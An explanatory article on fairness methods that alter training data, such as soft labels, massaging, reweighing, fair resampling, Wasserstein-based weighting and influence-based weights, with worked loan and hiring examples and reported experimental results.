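# Fairness by Relabelling Training Data with Soft Labels and Sample Weights

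## What are soft labels, sample weights and fair predictions?

A bank that wants a computer model to help with loan decisions usually trains it on the bank's own files. Each file holds a past applicant's details, such as income, debts and years in work, along with a yes or a no. This records whether a loan officer approved the application or, for people who got the money, whether they paid it back on time. A training algorithm uses these examples to produce a classifier, a rule that gives a yes or a no for new applicants. If the loan officers turned down women more readily than men with the same finances, a classifier that predicts their decisions well will do the same. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), who surveyed research on algorithmic fairness, list such biased records among the causes of unfair predictions.

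One response is to change the data before training. The bank replaces each yes or no with a probability, attaches a weight to each applicant's row, or does both. It chooses these numbers so that a model fitted to them should treat the groups more equally. It then gives the data to someone who trains an ordinary model without any fairness constraint.

### Features, labels and weights

The *features* $X$ are the information the model uses to make predictions. The *protected attribute* $A$ is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups whose predictions are compared. It may or may not be one of the features. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification*, allow for both cases, because a model that uses $A$ can reach a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the law forbids its explicit use in some applications.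 Leaving $A$ out does not make a model fair, because other features often predict it (a postcode may predict race quite well). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings.

The recorded outcome $Y$ is a *hard label*, either 0 or 1. Take repayment as the outcome, so that $Y=1$ for a borrower who repaid on time. Two people with identical files can still turn out differently, so the features do not settle $Y$. They do fix a probability, the *original score*:

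$$r(x) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repaying on time. Nobody observes this probability directly, so someone has to estimate it, normally by training a first model on the hard labels.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank sets a *decision threshold* and approves everyone who scores above it. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that approving a person who defaults costs $c$, and refusing a person who would have repaid costs $1-c$. For an applicant with score $r$, approval then has an expected cost of $c(1-r)$ and refusal an expected cost of $(1-c)r$, so approval is cheaper exactly when $r > c$. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1/2, and the resulting rule is the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which has the lowest error of any classifier on these data. That error is rarely zero. For example, the rule approves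 everyone with a score of 0.7, and about three in ten of them default.

A *soft label* is a probability used as the training target in place of the hard label. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the term for the true probability of a positive outcome given a person's features and group. They use only these labels and the group memberships to estimate the lowest error that any classifier can reach at a given level of fairness. In relabelling for fairness, the soft label deliberately differs from the true probability. It is a *transformed score* $r'(x)$, the original score adjusted to meet a fairness constraint. For example, an applicant whose original score was 0.62 might have a soft label of 0.7 in the new data.

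A *sample weight* sets how much one row counts in the training loss, the total error that the training algorithm tries to make small. With weights $w_i$ the algorithm minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L(\hat y(x_i), y_i)$$

where $L$ is the error on a single row. A row with weight 2 counts like two identical rows. Weights have uses outside fairness as well. Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, consider a mobile-money lender in one East African country that is expanding into another. They weight the old customers so that these resemble the new ones, and they choose the weights so that the groups' rates of positive outcomes also move closer together.

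### Three measures of fairness

Write $\hat Y$ for the model's decision, with $\hat Y = 1$ for approval. *Demographic parity* holds when the groups have equal rates of positive decisions:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$$

In practice, people tolerate a small gap. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and describes this threshold as a research convention with no legal force.

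*Mean score parity* compares the scores and leaves the decisions aside. It holds when the average score is the same in every group:

$$\mathbb{E}[r'(X) \mid A=0] = \mathbb{E}[r'(X) \mid A=1]$$

Mean score parity does not guarantee demographic parity. Suppose four men all have a score of 0.55, while four women have 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Both averages are 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves all of the men and half of the women. With a threshold of 0.6, it approves none of the men and still half of the women, so the threshold determines which group is favoured. Coston and colleagues therefore distinguish mean score parity from thresholded score parity, which is demographic parity at one particular threshold. Parity at every threshold would require the distribution of scores to be the same in each group. Averages are much easier to handle mathematically, so methods that compute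 fair soft labels, such as the FairScoreTransformer of Wei and colleagues, constrain averages instead.

Neither measure depends on who repays. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without any ill will if the bank has little data on women. Second, a perfectly accurate model can fail demographic parity. If 80 of 100 male applicants and 50 of 100 female applicants would repay, a model that predicted every case correctly would approve 80% of the men and 50% of the women.

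Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares people who share the same outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this means that true positive rates are equal, so the bank approves the same share of the people who would repay in each group. For $y=0$, it means that false positive rates are equal, so the bank approves the same share of the people who would default in each group. The perfect model in the example meets both conditions, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the condition for $y=1$. A version for scores requires the average score among repayers to match across groups, and likewise the average score among defaulters.

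A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still violate equalized odds. Pessach and Shmueli give the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the United States criminal justice system. Its accuracy was similar for African-Americans and white people, but it wrongly predicted future crime for African-Americans at twice the rate it did for white people. They also criticize equalized odds for treating $Y$ as the truth, which assumes that the outcomes were recorded without bias. That assumption is hard to accept for anyone who changes the labels because they distrust them.

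### Why log loss leads to the true probability

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the applicants to whom it gives 0.7 repay. One can check calibration overall or within each group, and calibration within groups can conflict with equalized odds. *Log loss* scores a predicted probability $q$ against an outcome $y$ as $-y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q)$, which grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error, the average of $(q-y)^2$ over people.

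Log loss has a property on which relabelling depends. Fix one set of features $x$ and write $p$ for the true probability $r(x)$. If the model predicts $q$ for everybody with these features, a share $p$ of them will have $y=1$ and the rest $y=0$, and the expected loss is

$$H(p,q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = -\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

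This is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it. The loss therefore falls until $q=p$ and rises afterwards, with a single minimum at the true conditional probability. For $p=0.7$, with natural logarithms:

| Prediction $q$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.639 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

Overconfidence is expensive. A prediction of 0.99 does far worse than an uninformative 0.5, even though repayment is the likelier outcome.

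Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper, and the Brier score is strictly proper too. Plain error counting is not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it records only which side of the threshold a prediction falls on, so it treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same. The difference matters in practice because log loss, often called cross-entropy, is commonly used to train neural networks and other models, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes. When log loss is used, an *unconstrained learner*, which is a standard algorithm that minimises prediction loss and has no fairness term, is already being trained to estimate a conditional probability.

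The derivation holds even if $p$ is not the real repayment rate. If we replace $p$ with the transformed score $r'(x)$, the expected loss is smallest when the model predicts $r'(x)$. The soft labels therefore determine the target for ordinary training. But this argument treats each $x$ separately, and a real model has limited flexibility and data, so it may be unable to match $r'(x)$ for every $x$ at once.

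The labels also have to stay soft. If the bank rounded every 0.7 up to 1, training would push the predictions for those people towards 1. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) shows the problem with a thought experiment in which the ideal probabilities are known. Training on them as soft labels returns exactly those probabilities, while training on thresholded versions gives a miscalibrated model. Drawing a random 0 or 1 for each person, with the right probability, would be correct on average but would add noise, which soft labels avoid. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) shows that in one simple case, with logistic loss, more examples than features and no redundant features, training on the true probabilities of a finite sample has exactly the same optimum as training on the whole population.

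### One soft label as two weighted rows

Many standard training programs accept only 0 or 1 as a label. They can still use soft labels if they accept sample weights. Take an applicant with soft label 0.7, for whom the model predicts $q$. The log loss on that row is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

We can replace the row with two copies that have the same features. One has hard label 1 and weight 0.7, and contributes $0.7\times(-\log q)$. The other has hard label 0 and weight 0.3, and contributes $0.3\times(-\log(1-q))$. Their sum equals the expression above for every $q$. The total training loss is the same function either way, so its minimum is in the same place.

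Wei and colleagues include each person $x_i$ twice in their training data, once with label 1 and weight $r'(x_i)$ and once with label 0 and weight $1-r'(x_i)$. The two weights add up to 1, so every person counts as much as before. Similarly, if seven of ten annotators mark a case as positive, training on all ten labels is equivalent to training on their average, apart from a constant factor. *Advancing sleep detection by modelling weak label sets* (2024) replaces the hard label with an average of this kind. For the Brier score, using weighted copies and using a soft label $p$ give losses that differ only by $p(1-p)$. This difference does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is again the same.

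The weights of a person's two copies need not add up to 1. Copies with weights 1.4 and 0.6 are equivalent to a soft label of 0.7 with a sample weight of 2. For any other pair, the soft label is likewise the first weight's share of the total, and the sample weight is the total. Changing labels and changing weights are therefore more similar than they look. The two classic techniques are massaging, which flips the hard labels of selected borderline cases, and reweighing, which weights each combination of group and label. Both change the balance of positive and negative examples the learner trains on. If an algorithm trains on random subsets of rows, as random forests usually do, it may pick one copy of a person and miss the other, and the equivalence then holds only on average.

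### Who changes the data and who trains the model

Researchers sort fairness methods by where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training algorithm, and post-processing changes the predictions of a trained model, for example by giving each group its own threshold. Relabelling is pre-processing, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) puts both modified labels and loss weights in that category. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing works with almost any model, in-processing typically gets the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and post-processing needs no retraining. Narla adds that pre-processing and in-processing both need access to the training pipeline, which a bank that buys its predictions from a vendor may not have.

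Pre-processing lets two parties, who may not know each other, share the work. In the arrangement that Wei and colleagues describe, the *data owner* transforms the outcomes and passes on the new data, or publishes them for anyone to use. The *modeller* trains a classifier on the data without regard for fairness, using any suitable algorithm, perhaps one that is easy to interpret. The data owner has no control over the model that makes the decisions, so its fairness depends on the modeller predicting the new labels well. A modeller who is careless or wants to discriminate can undo the data owner's work.

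## How do methods that flip labels or weight samples work?

Massaging and reweighing are both meant to make the groups' positive rates equal in the training data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) explains the two methods using an example of ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, so the positive rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

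Both methods bring this gap to zero and keep the total number of acceptances at six. Kamiran and Calders hold the total fixed because a positive decision often uses up something limited, such as a loan or a university place. They also want the final model to make predictions without an applicant's sex as an input, so they use the protected attribute only to prepare the data.

| Sex | Highest degree | Job type | Recorded label | Score | Label after massaging | Weight under reweighing |
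|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | High school | Board | 1 | 98% | 1 | 0.75 |
| M | University | Board | 1 | 89% | 1 | 0.75 |
| M | High school | Board | 1 | 98% | 1 | 0.75 |
| M | High school | Healthcare | 1 | 69% | **0** | 0.75 |
| M | University | Healthcare | 0 | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| F | University | Education | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.67 |
| F | High school | Education | 0 | 40% | **1** | 0.67 |
| F | None | Healthcare | 1 | 76% | 1 | 1.5 |
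| F | University | Education | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.67 |
| F | High school | Board | 1 | 93% | 1 | 1.5 |

### Massaging

Massaging changes some women's labels from 0 to 1 and the same number of men's labels from 1 to 0. To choose whose labels to change, it first trains a *ranker*, a model that gives each applicant a probability of acceptance. The scores in the table come from naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class.

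The method then ranks the rejected women from highest score to lowest (40%, 2%, 2%) in a promotion list, and the accepted men from lowest to highest (69%, 89%, 98%, 98%) in a demotion list. The people at the top of each list are the borderline cases, and changing their labels should affect the learner least.

The number of flips follows from the size of the gap. Suppose there are $n_f$ women and $n_m$ men among $n$ applicants, and the gap is $d$. Flipping $M$ pairs raises the women's rate by $M/n_f$ and lowers the men's rate by $M/n_m$. The gap disappears when these two changes add up to $d$, which gives

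$$M = d\,\frac{n_f\, n_m}{n} = 0.4 \times \frac{5\times 5}{10} = 1$$

So the method relabels the woman with a score of 40% as accepted and the man with a score of 69% as rejected, and each group now has three acceptances out of five. If $M$ is not a whole number, the method rounds it up, which gives the women a slightly higher acceptance rate.

No other way of reaching parity while keeping the same total changes fewer labels, but the number can still be large. Kamiran and Calders also use a census file of 48,842 people, in which the share with high incomes is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. By the same formula, reaching parity there requires changing about 2,100 pairs of labels, or roughly 4,200 labels.

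Massaging chooses whose labels to flip with a ranker trained on the biased record, but it compares women only with women and men only with men. A bias that lowers every woman's score without changing the women's order therefore doesn't affect the choice. But if the bias lowers some women's scores more than others', the women it hurts most may rank too low for promotion.

Massaging also stops as soon as the totals match. Kamiran and Calders contrast it with a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, which looks for people who fared differently from similar people in the other group and keeps relabelling until all the labels are consistent. They think the data from this second method is probably preferable legally, since it contains fewer contradictory decisions, but they leave open whether a classifier trained on it would be fairer.

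### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves every label as it is and gives each row a weight that depends only on the person's group and label:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{\Pr(A=a)\,\Pr(Y=y)}{\Pr(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the file this combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so under independence accepted women would make up $0.5\times0.6=30\%$ of the file. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of $0.3/0.2=1.5$. Rejected women get $0.2/0.3=0.67$, accepted men get $0.3/0.4=0.75$, and the one rejected man gets $0.2/0.1=2$.

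With these weights, the two accepted women count as three people and the three rejected women count as two. The accepted and rejected men also count as three and two. A mistake on an accepted woman now adds 2.25 times as much to the training loss as the same mistake on a rejected woman, which pushes the learner towards predicting acceptance for women more often.

This calculation needs no ranker and no assumptions about how the bias arose, whereas other methods derive their weights from an explicit model of biased labelling. However, it does not account for differences within a group. The accepted woman with a score of 93% and the one with 76% both get a weight of 1.5, although the second is closer to the boundary.

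For learners that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders change how often each row appears in the data. In their example of 40 people, 20 in each group, the disadvantaged group has 8 positive and 12 negative labels, and the favoured group has 12 positive and 8 negative. If label and group were independent, each of the four cells, one for each combination of group and label, would contain 10 people. *Uniform sampling* therefore draws 10 rows at random, with replacement, from each cell, so some rows are repeated and others are left out.

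*Preferential sampling* reaches the same totals by duplicating and deleting borderline rows, which it finds with a ranker. Among the ten job applicants, it would duplicate the accepted woman with the lowest score (76%) and the rejected man with 30%. It would delete the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) and the accepted man with 69%, the same two rows that massaging relabels. Both methods concentrate their changes near the decision boundary, where a small shift can alter a prediction.

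### How well the early methods worked

Kamiran and Calders first checked whether dropping the protected attribute would be enough. They trained a decision tree on four datasets, once with the attribute and once without it, and measured the gap in positive predictions:

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
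| Communities and crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91% | 17.92% |

The gap shrank substantially only on the Dutch data, where half of it remained. It grew slightly on the census income data.

The main experiment combined five ways of preparing the data with five learners. The preparations were reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two different rankers. The learners were naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict by a vote among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar training examples. The three datasets were the census income file, 60,420 records from the Dutch census, and 1,994 American communities classified by violent crime. Each test used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every row has been tested. Only the training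 rows were altered, so accuracy measures agreement with the original labels.

On the census income data, preferential sampling reduced the gap for the seven-nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.93% to 0.11%, while removing sex from the features lowered it only slightly. For the decision tree, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.48% to 3.32%, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Across the combinations, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and parity. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, although reweighing kept accuracy high. On the other two datasets, the gaps started at around 40% and also shrank considerably, with little loss of accuracy.

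Kamiran and Calders also compared their data preparation methods with two earlier methods that change the learning algorithm. On the census income data, among results with a gap between 0 and 4%, data preparation did about as well as decision trees built to avoid discrimination and clearly better than a modified naive Bayes.

The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a more favourable account of reweighing. It reports that, with suitable sampling, reweighing can keep accuracy higher than relabelling does, but that the resulting classifiers may be unstable. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can preserve more accuracy by removing less of the gap.

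The learner also affected how much of the gap disappeared. Kamiran and Calders massaged the census income data so that both groups had the same positive rate, then trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on it with between 1 and 19 neighbours. Accuracy and the gap in predictions both rose with the number of neighbours. This is probably because a massaged label often disagrees with the labels around it. A classifier that uses one neighbour will copy the new label, but with 19 neighbours the surrounding labels will outvote it, as they would an error in the data.

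### Equal rates in the data, unequal decisions

A small example shows that the learner need not be at fault. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a single feature $x$, which is either 0 or 1:

| | Share with $x=1$ | $\Pr(Y=1)$ when $x=1$ | $\Pr(Y=1)$ when $x=0$ | Overall positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Second group | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 50% |

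The overall rates are $0.8\times0.55+0.2\times0.30=0.50$ and $0.2\times0.90+0.8\times0.40=0.50$, so label and group are already independent. The formula for massaging therefore gives $M=0$ and every reweighing weight is 1, so neither method changes anything.

Of the people with $x=1$, 80% belong to the first group, so a model trained only on $x$ learns a probability of $0.8\times0.55+0.2\times0.90=0.62$ for them. For $x=0$ it learns $0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.40=0.38$. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects everyone with $x=1$ and nobody else, so it selects 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. These probabilities are correct given $x$, and the threshold gives the lowest possible error.

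Giving the model the group as an input does not equalise the selection rates. The model would learn all four probabilities in the table, and mean score parity would hold, with an average score of 0.50 in each group. But 0.55 and 0.90 are above the threshold and 0.30 and 0.40 are below it, so the model would again select 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

Making the label independent of the group fixes only the overall number of positives in each group, not how they are spread over the features, and the decisions depend on that spread. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) make the same point about fair data in general: a classifier trained on balanced data can still treat the groups differently as long as the features of real applicants depend on the group.

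### Choosing weights by their effect on decisions

Zeng and colleagues therefore start from the decisions they want and work back to the data. Their method, *Fair Up- and Down-Sampling*, also weights each combination of group and label, but sets the weights so that ordinary training produces the most accurate classifier within a chosen limit on disparity.

The first step is to find out what that classifier looks like. Assume that it may use the group, and write $\eta_a(x)$ for the probability of a positive outcome given features $x$ and group $a$. Approving a person instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by $\eta-(1-\eta)=2\eta-1$. It also raises the approval rate of the person's group, and by more if the group is small. Suppose that group 1 has the higher approval rate. The cheapest way to narrow the gap is to reverse the decisions that cost the least accuracy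 for each unit of gap they close. If $p_a$ is the share of people in group $a$, and $t$ is the price that the bank is willing to pay in accuracy, this leads to one threshold for each group:

$$H_1(t) = \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_1}, \qquad H_0(t)=\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_0}$$

At $t=0$ both thresholds are 1/2. As $t$ rises, group 1 faces a higher threshold and group 0 a lower one. Zeng and colleagues derive such thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical test with a limited error rate. They cover other measures of fairness with the general formula

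$$H_a(t)=\frac{1+t\,b_a}{2-t\,s_a}$$

where the constants $b_a$ and $s_a$ depend on the measure. For demographic parity, $s_a=0$, $b_1=1/p_1$ and $b_0=-1/p_0$, which gives the two thresholds above. For equal opportunity, $b_a=0$, and $s_a$ is plus or minus one divided by the share of all people who are in group $a$ and have a positive label.

An unconstrained learner uses a threshold of 1/2 for everybody, so the data have to do the work of the new thresholds. Theorem 5.1 of Zeng and colleagues says how. Let $p_{a,y}$ be the share of people in group $a$ with label $y$. Keep the features within each combination of group and label as they are, and change the shares to

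$$\tilde p_{a,1} = c_a\,(1-H_a(t))\,p_{a,1}, \qquad \tilde p_{a,0} = c_a\,H_a(t)\,p_{a,0}$$

where the constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ make the four shares add up to 1. For any permitted disparity $\delta$, let $t$ be the value closest to zero that brings the disparity within $\delta$. The theorem states that the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier for the new data is then the most accurate classifier for the *original* data among all those with a disparity of at most $\delta$.

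The core of the proof takes one line. Among people in group $a$ with features $x$, positives and negatives occur in the ratio $\eta$ to $1-\eta$. If positives have weight $1-H$ and negatives have weight $H$, the positive share in the new data is above 1/2 exactly when

$$(1-H)\,\eta > H\,(1-\eta) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta > H$$

So a threshold of 1/2 on the new data is the same as a threshold of $H$ on the original data. The constant $c_a$ multiplies both sides and cancels out.

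The same line applies to reweighing when the model has the group as an input. In the file of job applicants, accepted and rejected women have weights of 1.5 and 0.67. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so this is equivalent to a threshold of $0.67/(1.5+0.67)=0.31$ for women. For men it is $2/(0.75+2)=0.73$. Reweighing therefore lowers the threshold for women and raises it for men, as one would hope. But the size of the shift depends only on the groups' positive rates, so it is not guaranteed to equalise the decisions. In the example with 80% against 20%, the positive rates are equal, so the thresholds stay at 1/2.

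Fair Up- and Down-Sampling does change the thresholds in that example, to 0.55 for the first group and 0.45 for the second if the groups are of equal size and $t=0.05$. The second group's selection rate remains 20%. In the first group, everyone with $x=1$ is now exactly at the threshold, and the bank would have to approve a quarter of them by lottery to reach 20% as well. Ties like this arise because $x$ has only two values. Theorem 5.1 excludes ties by assuming that the scores vary continuously. Zeng and colleagues separately treat the general case, in which the best classifier may have to randomise.

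If the final model is not allowed to use the group, the best threshold depends on the features and rises with the probability that a person with those features belongs to the favoured group. In the example, parity then requires the same approval rate for $x=1$ and $x=0$, so the model cannot use its only feature, and its accuracy drops from 62% to 50%. With access to the group and the lottery, accuracy drops only to 59%.

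### Searching for the right amount of weighting

The value of $t$ that achieves a given disparity depends on the unknown distribution of the scores, so Zeng and colleagues find it by trial. The search works because the disparity, measured as group 1's rate minus group 0's, never increases as $t$ increases. They first train a classifier with $t=0$ and stop if its disparity is already within $\delta$. If the disparity is above $\delta$, the right value is positive, and they search between 0 and 1 by bisection:

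1. Take the midpoint of the interval as the new $t$ and compute the four shares.
2. Duplicate or remove rows to match these shares, train a classifier on the result, and measure its disparity on the original data.
3. If the disparity is still above $\delta$, $t$ is too small, so the midpoint becomes the lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

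If group 0 is the favoured one, the search runs between −1 and 0, with $-\delta$ as the target.

Drawing a new sample at every step would make the measured disparity fluctuate, so Zeng and colleagues keep most of the previous sample and add or remove only the rows they need to. They can also save time by adjusting $t$ while a single model trains, instead of retraining at each step. In their experiments with neural networks, they trained for a quarter of the planned time and then updated $t$ 15 times, which determines $t$ to within about 0.00003.

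They tested the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. When no disparity was permitted, logistic regression trained on 10,000 resampled rows reached 72.2% accuracy, against a theoretical best of 72.7%, but an average disparity of 1.3 percentage points remained. When the permitted disparity was 10, 20 or 30 points, it met the limit on average and its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the best possible.

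On real data they trained a small neural network 50 times, with a new random split into training and test data each time. The average gaps in positive decisions on two of the datasets were:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, target | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Census income, achieved | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.154 |
| COMPAS, target | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
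| COMPAS, achieved | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The averages are close to the targets, but single runs vary. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the standard deviation was between 0.024 and 0.037, so one run could easily miss the target by three percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues also compared their method, Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, with FAWOS, which creates artificial positive examples for the disadvantaged group. At its basic setting, FAWOS creates enough of them to give both groups the same ratio of positives to negatives, so it too produces parity in the data. FAWOS reduced the disparity in decisions, but it lost more accuracy than Fair Up- and Down-Sampling at every level of disparity.

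The search requires a data owner to train classifiers, and the owner measures disparity only for those classifiers. This is a drawback if the owner wants to give the data to an unknown user, who may train a different model. Theorem 5.1 concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which every good learner approximates, so another accurate model should behave similarly, though a very different kind of model may not.

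### Staying close to the original data

Fair Up- and Down-Sampling determines how many rows of each kind the new data should contain, but it picks the rows at random. FairWASP (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses rows by giving each one its own weight and looking for the weights that change the dataset least.

They measure the change by the *Wasserstein distance*. Each row starts with one unit of weight, which can be moved to other rows, and the less similar two rows are, the greater the distance between them. Each move is scored by multiplying the weight moved by the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total score for turning the original weights into the new ones. If it is small, any quantity that varies smoothly with the features and labels has nearly the same average in the original and reweighted datasets, and models trained on them should perform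 similarly. Earlier reweighting methods gave no guarantee of this kind.

With weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ that are non-negative and add up to $n$, FairWASP solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; W(\theta,\text{original}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr_\theta(Y=y\mid A=a)}{\Pr(Y=y)} \le 1+\varepsilon \;\text{ for all } a, y$$

The constraint requires each group's rate of each label in the weighted data to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the overall rate in the original data. A variant compares the groups' rates with each other.

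Xiong and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption, whole-number weights do as well as any others. A row with weight 0 drops out and a row with weight 2 appears twice, so the result is an ordinary dataset that works with any learner. The proof turns the fairness constraints into penalties. Each row's unit of weight then goes to the row with the lowest combined penalty for moving the weight and for unfairness. If there are no ties, the whole unit goes to one row, so each final weight is the number of units that row received.

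The assumption rules out ties. Xiong and colleagues say that it almost always holds in practice, but it is more restrictive than that suggests. If the best way to reach the limit requires 3.5 accepted women, the true optimum has to split a row between two destinations. However, no more rows need splitting than there are fairness constraints, so the difference is negligible in a file of thousands of rows.

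FairWASP is also fast because it solves for only a few dual variables, at most two for each combination of group and label, whereas a direct formulation has a variable for every pair of rows. On simulated datasets of up to 12,800 rows, it finished within five seconds. Two commercial solvers, Gurobi and Mosek, exceeded a one-hour limit once the datasets had more than 10,000 rows.

Xiong and colleagues trained a small neural network on four real datasets, preparing the training data in different ways, including the reweighing of Kamiran and Calders. They measured the difference in average predictions between groups and the area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Over ten random splits, FairWASP usually gave one of the best combinations of the two.

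These results describe average outcomes on particular datasets, but the constraint concerns only the labels in the data. In the example with 80% against 20%, the original file already satisfies the constraint at a distance of zero, so FairWASP would give every row a weight of 1 and the trained model would make the same decisions as before.

### Weights from the influence of single rows

A further family of methods asks how each training row affects the fairness of the trained model. Removing one row, retraining and measuring the change would answer this, but doing so for every row takes far too long. An *influence function* estimates the answer from a single trained model. Let $L_i$ be the loss on row $i$, $g$ a quantity of interest such as the gap between groups, and $B$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the weight of row $i$ rises from 1 to $1+\epsilon$,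 then approximately

$$\Delta g \approx -\frac{\epsilon}{n}\,\nabla g^{\top} B^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

where $\nabla$ denotes derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. The product $B^{-1}\nabla L_i$ describes how the parameters shift when row $i$ counts for more, and $\nabla g$ describes how that shift changes the gap. Two accepted women can now have quite different weights, because one row may barely move the model while the other moves it a lot. Since $g$ measures the model's behaviour, these weights can respond to unequal decisions even when the labels are already balanced.

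In *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, Li and Liu (2022) estimate each row's influence on fairness and predictive performance, then compute a weight for each row under constraints on both. On several tabular datasets, they achieved equal opportunity without reducing performance, while earlier methods reduced it noticeably. This result is more plausible for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, because a perfectly accurate model satisfies equal opportunity.

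*IFFair* (2025) instead chooses weights that reduce the disparity in influence between the groups. In tests with two neural networks and seven datasets, it achieved better trade-offs than earlier pre-processing methods for 12 pairings of a fairness measure with a performance measure.

The formula for influence is only accurate for small changes in the weights, and it uses the parameters of one particular model. Influence-based weights therefore suit a bank that knows which model it will train. A data owner who publishes the weights for others to use must assume that the rows that matter for the owner's model also matter for the other users' models.

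## How are fair soft labels calculated?

Massaging replaces a whole label, and reweighing applies the same weight to everyone who shares a group and a label. Soft labels allow finer changes, because a data owner can change one applicant's label from 0.5 to 0.7 and another's from 0.9 to 0.95. The FairScoreTransformer chooses these numbers by solving an optimisation problem that finds the scores closest to the original ones among all scores that meet a fairness constraint.

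### Two earlier probabilistic methods

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change features and labels together. Their method replaces each person's record with one drawn at random, using probabilities found by solving an optimisation problem. As Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the method keeps the distribution of the data as close to the original as it can, subject to limits on discrimination and on how much any individual's record may change. The second limit could, for example, stop it from turning an applicant with no income into a high earner. With suitable measures of closeness and change, the problem is convex or quasiconvex, which makes the best solution much easier to find.

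A random mapping between whole records involves very many probabilities. Wei and two colleagues, who had all worked on the 2017 method, ran into computational problems with it and had to use fewer features when comparing it with the FairScoreTransformer.

Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, leave the recorded labels in place but treat them as unreliable evidence about fair labels that nobody has observed. Write $\bar y$ for the unobserved *target label* and $q(x)$ for the model's probability that $\bar y=1$. A few fixed probabilities, different for each group, link the target label to the recorded one:

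$$\Pr(y=1\mid x,a) = \Pr(y=1\mid \bar y=1,a)\,q(x) + \Pr(y=1\mid \bar y=0,a)\,(1-q(x))$$

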